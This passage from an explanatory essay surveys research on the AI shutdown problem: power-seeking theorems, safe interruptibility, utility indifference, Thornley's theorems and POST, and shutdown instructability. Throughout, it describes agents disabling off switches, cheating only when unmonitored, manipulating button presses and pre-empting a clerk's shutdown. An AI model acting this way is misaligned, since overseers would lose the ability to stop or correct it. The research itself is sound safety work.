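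The theorem covers agents that behave optimally and observe all of a finite environment. For the general shutdown result, the agents must also maximise average reward over an unlimited run, so that the distant future counts as much as the present. "Most" refers to a count of rearrangements, not an estimate of which rewards people will choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards. They expect, but do not prove, that their conclusions extend to learned policies, which are rarely optimal. They also conjecture, without proof, that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

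The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either people can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's many states are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

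This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorem to predict what a real system will do. It doesn't affect the 100-step example, which doesn't depend on counting states. The agent in that example avoids being off because being off earns nothing. In the theorem, shutdown can have any reward, but some other option is usually better because there are so many of them.

Philosophers have also tested convergence without relying on reinforcement learning. J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would choose. He found some bias towards options that leave more choices later, but, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he would give no better than even odds that the agent promotes its own survival. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He adds that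 it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, and that the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This dispute matters most for agents whose goals are unknown. When people know an agent's goals, as with the coffee robot, they can work out directly whether shutdown would interfere with them.

### Trained systems and competing goals

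A trained system may not maximise anything. Tarsney assumes that his agents maximise expected utility, but he calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and doubts the usual argument that enough optimisation would produce such agents. Still, an agent does not have to be a perfect maximiser for the incentive to disable the switch to matter. If the chance of a stop in the 100-step example is 2 per cent, disabling the switch yields 99, compared with 98.2 for leaving it on, and an imperfect maximiser might not disable it. If the chance is 50 per cent, the figures are 99 and 55, a difference that even crude learning could detect.

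A second reply is that training might favour agents that resist being switched off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) conjectures that a highly capable future system with harmful long-term goals would behave well in training to avoid penalties, and that the reward for this behaviour would reinforce those goals.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) offers a proof that, among the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in training, only a small minority favour shutdown in a new situation where the agent has many ways to carry on. Any function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours carrying on by swapping two rewards that training never tested. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that this makes resistance likely only if the agent is equally likely to learn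 any of these functions, whereas real models generalise from their training. A model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never met one. Thorstad is right that the assumption is implausible for language models, but generalisation can also lead a model to resist shutdown. An agent with long practice at getting round obstacles might treat a shutdown as another obstacle, and only experiments on actual models can show whether it does.

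Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent need not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The chess robot turns violent only because it cares about nothing except chess. In the 100-step example, an agent that counted disobedience as a loss of 89 units or more would never gain by disabling the switch, even if it were certain that someone would otherwise switch it off. But if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is correct, intelligence alone will not give an agent this second concern, so training or design has to instill it and make it strong enough.

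### Short tasks

The agent also has less incentive to disable the switch when few steps remain. In general, disabling it increases the agent's expected reward only when *p* is greater than the reward it gives up to disable the switch divided by the reward it would lose if stopped. If disabling the switch uses up 1 unit of reward and two steps remain after the stop, *p* must exceed 50 per cent. If only one step remains, disabling the switch never increases the expected reward.

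Short tasks therefore offer real but limited protection. Disabling a software switch might take a single command. If that used up only a hundredth of a unit, the threshold for the 12-step task would fall from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Many useful jobs also have no natural end, such as the invoice agent's standing instruction to leave no invoice unpaid. The company could divide that job into daily batches and start a fresh agent each morning. An agent that cared only about its own batch would have little reason to resist a shutdown in the evening. But if it expected the clerk to stop it at noon, it could send every payment to the bank at nine. The shutdown would then come too late to stop any of the payments, and the agent would lose nothing by it.

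## Can a learning system be interrupted without learning to prevent it?

The off-switch task showed that an agent can learn by trial and error to avoid interruptions it never foresaw. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong asked which learning algorithms cause this and how to prevent it. They found that, in simple cases, whether an algorithm causes it depends on a single term in its learning formula.

### The warehouse robot

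"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so the robot gets a larger reward for it. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back in. The person only wants to keep the robot dry, but the robot may learn to avoid fetching boxes because the interruptions reduce its reward.

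The robot does one job a day. In the morning it chooses between sorting and going outside, where it can pick up a box or turn back. On wet days, the person forces it to turn back. Suppose sorting earns 6 points, fetching a box earns 10, and the robot earns 0 if someone carries it in. (In the original, sorting earns 0.6 and fetching earns 1.)

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of estimates. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the algorithm moves that entry part of the way towards what the agent has just experienced. Two standard algorithms do this as follows, leaving out the usual discount on later rewards:

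- Q-learning: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + max *Q*(*s′*, ·)]
- Sarsa: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the situation it is now in, *a′* is the action it takes there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The formulas differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for any action available in the new situation, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent takes.

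Both algorithms learn that picking up a box is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0, but they value going out differently. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 10 on dry days and towards 0 on wet ones. With α at 0.1, an estimate of 5 rises to 5.5 after a dry day and falls to 4.5 after a wet one, so it hovers around 5. That is less than 6, so the Sarsa robot stays inside. Picking up a box is always the best action available outside, so Q-learning moves its estimate towards 10 whatever the weather, and its robot keeps going out.

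Q-learning is an off-policy algorithm, which means it can learn the value of one policy while the agent follows another. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including what people force it to do. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change to Sarsa. When the algorithm updates its estimate, *a′* is an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even if a person made the robot do something else. The robot would pick up a box if left alone in the yard, so the update uses 10. They proved that this version, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible, as Q-learning already is.

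As a result, the Q-learning robot averages 5 points a day, when it could have averaged 6 by staying in. The argument that agents have a reason to avoid being switched off assumes that they maximise the reward they will actually get. Q-learning instead finds the behaviour that would earn the most if nobody interfered.

### A button that sometimes fails

To make this work in general, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, and not as something that happens to it in the world. Their interruption scheme has three parts. An initiation function, *I*, takes the agent's history so far and returns the probability that an interruption should start, for example 1 when an operator has sent a stop signal. An interruption policy, π^INT, determines what the agent does in the meantime. The third part, θ, caps the probability that the interruption takes effect.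 If π is the agent's own policy, its actual behaviour is the mixture

θ*I* · π^INT + (1 − θ*I*) · π.

When *I* is 1 and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times out of ten and otherwise carries on as before. θ is the chance that the button works when pressed, not the chance that somebody presses it.

A button that always works can keep the agent from learning. If someone carried the robot in every time it went out, it would never pick up a box, so it would never learn that doing so is worth 10. Orseau and Armstrong therefore require the button to fail on purpose some of the time, with θ, the probability that it works, starting below 1 and rising towards it. In one schedule they prove sufficient, the button works with probability 1 − 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit to a situation, and the agent, when left alone, tries a random action with probability 1/√*n*. The chance that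 the agent both escapes interruption and experiments is then 1/√*n* × 1/√*n* = 1/*n*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which guarantees that the agent never stops experimenting. If the chance fell as 1/*n*², the sum would stay below 2, and the agent might give up on an action for good before learning its value.

On this schedule, the button works 90 per cent of the time on the hundredth visit and 99 per cent on the ten-thousandth. Whether it works is decided at random again at every step, so an operator who keeps pressing will soon succeed, but one step may be enough to take the agent over a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster.

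The formal definition takes an agent that has learned under interruptions until time *t* and compares two futures without further interruptions, one in which it follows its own policy and one in which it follows the best possible policy. The agent is safely interruptible if the gap in reward between the two shrinks to zero as *t* grows, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some choice of θ that rises to 1. A weaker version requires only the average gap to vanish. Both futures start from the same history, so earlier damage, such as a broken robot arm, counts equally against each.

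This definition does not mention the off switch. If the shortest route to the boxes happened to run over a button that disabled the switch, a safely interruptible robot would take that route, because it would be the best route if nobody were ever going to interrupt the robot.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function, but operators often interrupt an agent because its reward function is faulty. If a safely interruptible invoice agent earns reward in training for every reminder it pays, it will learn to pay reminders as reliably as if the clerk had never stepped in. The property that keeps her interruptions from teaching the agent to evade her also keeps them from teaching it that the payments were wrong, so she has to correct the reward separately.

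### Blind to interruptions, blind to damage

Q-learning is unaffected by the rain only if the training log records the action that the person forced on the robot. Suppose the log instead records that on wet days the robot chose to pick up a box and got nothing. Picking up a box is then worth only 5 on average, so going out is also worth 5, and the Q-learning robot stays inside like the Sarsa one.

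*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any case in which an agent's actions differ from the ones its policy selected. It tested four algorithms on the off-switch task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa that updates on the agent's own choices left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to disable it. An evolution strategy tries many variants of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward. Because it uses only these totals, it cannot distinguish a forced action from a bad decision. Earlier work had attributed the difference between algorithms to whether they were on-policy or off-policy, but the version of Sarsa that left the switch alone is also on-policy.

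The same four algorithms were then tested with a flask of whisky. Drinking it gave the agent a small reward but made many of its later actions random, so it had trouble reaching the main reward. The two algorithms that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, while the two that had disabled the switch avoided it. An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions also ignores interference it causes itself. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by logging the forced action when a human stops the agent and the intended action when the agent impairs itself, but they have to know beforehand which kind of interference they are dealing with.

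Another of Langlois and Everitt's tests suggests that this blindness can help an overseer. The agent could complete a real task honestly for 2 points or exploit a flaw in the reward for 3. A supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and, if the agent cheated there, aborted the real task with a 3-point penalty. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in the real task. Q-learning tried to cheat in both, and the supervisor caught it. Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learning agent, despite its lower score, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

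### Two cars on a narrow road

When several agents learn in the same environment, each can also learn from interruptions of the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. It loses a little reward for being too close but earns more overall, because Adam then never brakes. One day there is snow on the road and Adam wants to slow down, but he is afraid to, even though his brakes still work perfectly.

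Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not solve this, because the 2016 definition compares an agent with the best policy. With several learners, one car has no best policy until the other's behaviour is settled. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the definition with a condition on each step of learning, which they call dynamic safe interruptibility. Given the agents' current estimates, the situation and the action, the probability of any particular update must not depend on how often interruptions take effect. The agents must also keep trying every action in every situation.

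Under Q-learning, agents satisfy the condition if they can see each other's actions, because each can then attribute an outcome to the right combination of actions. They don't satisfy it if they see only their own actions. In the counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 but picks at random a fifth of the time, so it plays 0 in 10 per cent of rounds. If people then start interrupting it by forcing it to play 1, and nine in ten interruptions take effect, it plays 0 in only 1 per cent of rounds. The first agent now almost never earns a point by playing 0, and it can't attribute this change to the interruptions because it can't see the second agent's actions.

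The remedy is to signal every agent whenever someone interrupts any of them, and to delete those steps from what they learn. However, Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories can itself distort learning, and a forum post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, works through an example. For a simpler example, suppose the warehouse robot can also visit a second yard, where one time in three it finds a box worth 12 and otherwise finds nothing, for an average of 4. If someone stops the robot whenever that yard turns out to be empty, and the programmers delete those days, every remaining visit earned 12, so the robot will prefer that yard even though it is the worst job it has.

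El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by deleting single steps instead of whole days, so the robot would still remember arriving at an empty yard. Their proof also assumes that whether an interruption occurs at a step doesn't depend on how that step turns out.

Their university publicised the work with fewer reservations than the paper contains. In Brouet's *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (2017), Alexandre Maurer, one of the researchers, says they could use the method on the Terminator with the same results. The proofs cover only agents that store their estimates in a table, observe the whole situation and face a finite number of situations. The paper leaves neural networks to future work and notes that a network might overfit to the situations that interruptions push the agents into.

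### Keeping the agent busy in a simulation

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison took a different approach in *Enter the Matrix*. When the operator presses a button, software disconnects the agent from the robot's sensors and motors and connects it to a simulation of the same place. The operator then steers the real robot to safety while the agent keeps working and earning reward in the simulation. The interruption doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so the agent has no reason to learn to prevent it.

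Returning the agent to the robot is harder, because the robot is somewhere else by then and the agent would lose reward on the journey back. The software therefore makes a copy of the agent and switches off the copy's learning. The copy drives the robot back until it reaches a place that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received. The original agent stays in the simulation until then.

Riedl and Harrison tried this in a small grid. Over 1,000 steps, the agent earned 10 points for each step at its workplace and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked past the button and occasionally pressed it.

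| Condition | Points | Did the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions with the simulation | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, but immediate return to the robot | 9,758 | No |

The agent in the third row used Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong had proved safely interruptible. The log probably explains this result too. In this grid the person moved the agent away from its workplace, and if the algorithm treats that move as something the world did, it counts the loss against leaving the button working. The last row is also less reassuring than it looks, because when the button was one square away from its original position and there was no penalty for being elsewhere, the agent that returned immediately learned to disable the button every time.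 The agent that returned gradually did not.

In the fourth row, the real robot spent 263 of the 1,000 steps away from its workplace, and the agent counted full reward for all of them. So the method depends on a convincing false record. If the work were easier in the simulation than in reality, the agent could learn to press the button itself. A grid is easy to simulate, but an invoice agent would need a simulated bank and simulated suppliers who answer its emails. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that their method always works, and they say it guarantees nothing if the agent can inspect and change its own code.

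### Language models and the length limit

Reinforcement learning for language models generally uses policy-gradient methods rather than tables of estimates. These methods make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classifies them, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible in their standard form, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all methods that search directly for a good policy could be fixed so easily.

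A common method for training language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a model controls the warehouse robot and makes four attempts. It stays in twice, earning 6 each time, and goes out twice, earning 10 on the dry day and 0 on the wet one. The group's average is 5.5, so staying in scores half a point above average and going out, which averages 5, scores half a point below. Training therefore shifts the model towards staying in, as Sarsa would.

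Something similar happens in practice, though software does the interrupting rather than a person. When a model practises on mathematics problems, developers set a maximum length for its answers, and the software cuts off any that exceed it. At the start of one training run described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the limit cut off about 40 per cent of answers. An unfinished answer usually scores zero even if it was heading for the right result, so the model can raise its score by being cut off less often. *DAPO* (2025) describes another training system, which goes further by penalising such answers by default, and notes that this can punish sound reasoning merely for being long.

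The alternative is to leave the unfinished answers out of training, which amounts to deleting interrupted histories. *EasyPPO* (2026) tested this with PPO, a related method that trains a second network to predict the model's reward. When developers excluded unfinished answers from the training of both networks, scores on finished answers improved, but the model overran the limit more and more often, until nearly every answer was cut off. The second network had learned to predict an answer's reward as if the model would finish it. Unlike the penalty, which taught the model to avoid the cutoff, deletion left it with too little incentive to finish in time.

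Being cut off by a length limit is only analogous to being interrupted by a human, because the limit is a fixed rule that the model triggers by its own behaviour, and developers usually want the model to finish in time. But the experiments show that both of the obvious ways to handle an interrupted attempt affect a language model's behaviour.

A more direct test would interrupt a language model repeatedly during training and check whether it learns to disable the switch. Çağatan and Zhao came close by training small models with GRPO on four of the nine gridworld tasks, but the off-switch task was not among them. In one of the four, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models chose the shortcut so readily that they seldom tried the safe route, and training then reinforced the habit. The largest model earned about 40 points of visible reward, but only about 25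 on a hidden measure that always counts the penalty. If off switches work the same way, whether a model learns to disable one depends largely on its first few attempts. A model that never tries to disable the switch won't learn that doing so increases its reward, but one that already understands switches may try it early.

### Agents that know about the switch

Orseau and Armstrong wanted their results to be relevant to very capable systems, so they considered an idealised agent that no real computer could run. It works through a list of every possible computable world and acts on the first one that fits its experience. They could not use AIXI, the best-known agent of this kind, because without extra exploration it may never learn to act optimally. They proved that a version that explores more is safely interruptible, in the weaker sense, in all deterministic computable worlds. They offered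 this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because it expects to lose reward.

The counterexample is narrow because the agent, however intelligent, plans as if it will always carry out its own future actions. The interruption scheme is part of the agent, outside the world it reasons about, so the agent never considers that someone might override it. Hudson (2025) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the proposal works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out both the agent itself and the shutdown signals. An agent that knows it is a program on a computer that people can turn off doesn't meet that condition. For agents that do maximise the reward they expect to receive, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' corrigibility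 criteria across a broad class of problems that include a shutdown action and a way for the agent to tamper with its own reward.

Sometimes people also want an agent to plan for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that its operators stop every night at 2 a.m. The robot should not resist, but it also should not be halfway up the stairs with a box at that time. A robot that always acts as if nobody will interrupt it again cannot prepare for the stop, and they suggest that this problem may need a completely different solution.

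The problem is most direct for a language model, because it learns about off switches from its training text before anyone interrupts it. If the invoice agent finds an email in which the clerk says she will turn it off at noon, there is no interrupted step yet for Safe Sarsa to correct or for a pruning rule to delete. The agent's next action depends on how it has learned to respond to such information.

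## Can an AI be given goals that leave it willing to be stopped?

How an agent responds when it learns it will be shut down depends on how much it values being off compared with continuing to run. Since 2015, researchers have tried to specify preferences that would lead an agent to leave its off switch alone even when it fully understands the switch.

### Five demands on one utility function

Soares and colleagues began with a small model. The agent acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The programmers have one utility function for the agent's normal work, *N*, which may contain mistakes, and another, *S*, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function that meets five demands:

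1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues *N*.

The third demand is there because an agent that would rather be off might do something harmful just to make people press the button.

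Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of adding penalties to *N* for deceiving people or blocking the button, because the agent would still gain by staying on. It would therefore have a reason to search for forms of deception that the penalty's definition didn't cover.

Another approach is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the reward is too low, the agent will try to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will try to cause it. The right amount also changes as the agent works. For example, if an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown wins a lottery, it has more to lose by shutting down, and the fixed reward becomes too low.

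### Paying the agent for what it loses

Suppose, as in the earlier 100-step example, that continuing to run is worth 100 to the invoice agent and being stopped is worth 10. If there is a 50% chance that the clerk will press the button, the agent gains by disabling it, even if doing so reduces the agent's total by 1.

Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong developed, removes this incentive by compensating the agent for whatever it loses when someone presses the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's utility is *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* + *f* if somebody does, where

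*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*].

Here *a* is the agent's first action, and E is the expected value given what follows the vertical bar. In the example, *f* is 100 − 10 = 90, so being stopped is now worth 10 + 90 = 100, the same as running on. If the agent gives up 1 to disable the button, running on is worth only 99, and the compensation falls to match. The agent therefore leaves the button alone. It also shuts down when the clerk presses the button, because its second action can't change the compensation and so its choice depends only on *S*.

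But suppose the button is broken. The agent expects 100 if it leaves the button alone. Repairing it subtracts 1, so the agent would then expect 99 whether or not the clerk presses it. The agent therefore has no reason to repair the button, because the compensation that removed its reason to disable a working button also removed any benefit from having one.

This violates the fourth demand, and Soares and colleagues proved that the size of the danger makes no difference. Until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if it believed nobody ever would. In their example, an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose it gains 0.01 in utility by leaving out a stop function, and *S* assigns −1,000 to a shutdown in which the machinery keeps running. The agent still leaves the stop function out, because the compensation grows to 1,100 and cancels the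 loss.

That belief can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it got a bad result, so that people would press the button for it.

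They thought that reasoning differently about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but that the repair problem was harder. Causal indifference, a later variant that Taylor proposed in 2016, makes progress on both. As Carey and Everitt describe it, the agent adds up its prospects in two imagined cases, one in which people tell it to continue and one in which they tell it to stop, ignoring any influence it has over which one occurs. Suppose an order to stop is worth 10 if the button works and 0 if it doesn't. Repairing the button is worth 99 + 10 = 109, and leaving it broken is worth 100 + 0 = 100, so the agent repairs it. But it still has no reason to keep people properly informed. If the clerk hasn't noticed the duplicate payments, the agent gains nothing by telling her.

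### A safety layer for a car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tried to repair utility indifference with what he calls a safety layer, a set of correction terms that designers add to an agent's existing reward function. He tested it on a simulated agent that runs a car factory and predicts the future perfectly. At first the agent earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public presses a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can delay the press by lobbying, but it builds a tenth fewer cars in each step it spends lobbying. Without the safety layer, it lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. With a compensation term that the agent recalculates at the moment of the press, it built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, however effective Holtman made the lobbying.

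Holtman attributes part of the earlier failure to how Soares and colleagues modelled the agent. They placed its utility function outside the world, where nothing could alter it, so the agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman stored the function in the agent's computer, so his agent tries to keep the whole function intact, including the part that governs what happens after the button press.

The agent still neglected the equipment it would need after the button was pressed. In one simulation, it wouldn't give up a single petrol car to stop its ability to build electric cars from being destroyed. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent pursuing the goals that apply after the press could no longer reach a minimum level of success. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car.

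His proof that the layer works rests on three assumptions. The agent must always have a best action that leaves its reward function untouched. The reward function must give the same scores whichever agent uses it. And the rest of the world must respond in the same way whichever reward function is stored in the agent, although a more complex version of the layer does not need this last assumption. Holtman shows how the first assumption can fail with an example in which a cat offers the agent petrol cars to delete its compensation term. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for altering its reward function, it held out until the offer reached about 5,000 cars. But if the penalty is too large, the agent may spend heavily on protection against meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatens to tamper with it.

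The agent must also lose something by disabling the button. It was willing to disable the button when doing so raised car production by 1 per cent, but left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1 per cent. Holtman therefore suggests that a control centre keep sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue, and that the agent treat a missing message as a press of the button. This design also deals with the broken button, because a fault in the connection stops the agent.

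Holtman says his agents satisfy all five demands, but the fourth depends partly on an assumption. His agent avoids building an unstoppable assembly line for petrol cars because those cars would count against it after the button is pressed. It has no such reason to avoid an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because its reward function doesn't count engines. He expects advanced agents to prefer helpers they can stop and reassign, and treats that as sufficient. Three years later, Carey and Everitt classed his method as a form of utility indifference and concluded that no algorithm yet met all the criteria.

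### Thornley's three theorems

These failures might be due to the particular formulas. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which general features of an agent cause such failures. He defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely, where the choice affects nothing else. It has six conditions:

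- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes it is indifferent about.
- If it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.

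If an agent meets all six conditions and prefers the outcome it expects when the button isn't pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers the outcome it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. Only an agent with no preference between the two outcomes can be relied on to have no motive to do either.

The second theorem shows how rare that lack of preference is. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and four in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a short run to four in a long one, because it prefers four short-run facts to three. It can therefore be indifferent about at most six of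 the 36 pairs and must have a preference about the rest.

This theorem assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often violate this condition. For example, someone who can't choose between job offers in two cities usually still can't choose if one employer adds €50 a year. She wasn't exactly indifferent, because then the extra €50 would have made her prefer that offer.

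Tampering usually takes time and effort, which might be enough to deter an agent. The third theorem shows that this protection weakens as agents become more patient. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which is a modest amount of patience for a useful assistant. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down right after finding 50 facts and first spending another day finding nothing. It must then prefer finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down. So it will give up 50 facts' worth of work today to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, and a more patient agent would give up more.

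Designers can make an agent safer by making it impatient. In the earlier 100-step example, an agent that counted each step half as much as the one before never gained by disabling its switch. But an equally impatient invoice agent would give little weight to a debt due next week. Thornley considers impatience promising as long as people can make tampering require a greater sacrifice than the agent will accept, but notes that the more impatient an agent is, the less useful it is.

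Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. On a walk, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system could prefer to keep running until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer to comply. If it cares about respecting people's wishes, it isn't indifferent between obeying a request and evading it, so it violates the third condition. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that shutdown resistance is likely. Thornley uses it as a list of conditions, at least one of which a designer must break to be sure that an agent won't tamper with the button. He and Thorstad disagree about whether training could reliably break the third one.

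### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley found most of the other conditions hard to give up. An agent would be useless if it didn't think one step ahead or didn't care about its chances of success. Utility indifference violates the first condition, with the results described above. Thornley proposes giving up completeness.

Under this proposal, an agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Thornley calls the principle POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", and develops it in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). The fact-finding agent would still prefer more facts to fewer when comparing two short runs or two long runs, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs. This lack of preference differs from indifference because it would persist even if the long run yielded an extra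 fact.

Suppose that if the agent disables the off switch, it finds one fewer fact, whether the run is short or long. An agent that judges each length separately would do worse at both lengths by disabling the switch, so it leaves the switch alone. The same reasoning suggests that it wouldn't give up a fact to repair a broken switch either, so POST seems to share that weakness with utility indifference.

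Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way, in experiments that Thorstad describes. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the agent's actions. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could delay the end of the game by stepping on a button. The training reward, called DReST, is lower for the same coins if an agent keeps choosing games of the same length, which encourages it to vary the length.

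Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on two measures. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the run has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer run nine times in ten scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects in a run of a given length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both.

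An agent can score high for neutrality and still press the button that delays its shutdown. If it gives up nothing by pressing, a perfectly neutral agent choosing between two trajectory lengths delays its shutdown half the time. The argument for POST is that such an agent won't give anything up to resist shutdown, so POST, like Holtman's design, depends on making the agent give something up if it resists.

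Thorstad mainly objects to the loss in performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a two-step game, or press the button and collect two coins in five steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins. A neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 1.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects every coin available at each length. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and the ordinary one would get 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

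The loss matters most when people want the agent to keep itself running. If the invoice agent's login expires at noon and renewing it takes one click and has no downside, a neutral agent might still renew it only half the time. The company could have a person or a separate program renew the login, which would also keep the agent from deciding how long it runs. That answers Thorstad's objection for routine office work, but not for jobs where the agent has to keep itself running and nobody can help.

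### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The proposals so far describe an agent's preferences, while Carey and Everitt describe how the agent and the person overseeing it behave. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new window when she does.

They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. Obedience means that it shuts down, along with any agents it has created, whenever the person asks. Vigilance means that the person asks whenever stopping would be better than continuing, given what she knows. The agent has to ensure this, for instance by not deceiving her. Caution means that shutting the agent down would never leave people worse off overall than some neutral baseline. Without this condition, an invoice agent could convert the company's records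 to a format that only it can read. The clerk would then be right not to stop it, since stopping it would be a disaster.

Such an agent provably benefits the person. Whenever stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as one that always shuts down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down leaves people no worse off than at the baseline.

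Carey and Everitt also compare this with an agent that shuts down whenever it should, whatever people tell it. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates the user, works out what she really wants and then does the opposite of what she says. She gets a good result as long as the chatbot reads her correctly, unless what she wants is for it to obey her. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a form of human control. Under this form of control, if the person's wishes changed without making her less vigilant, the agent would still do at least as well as it would by shutting down.

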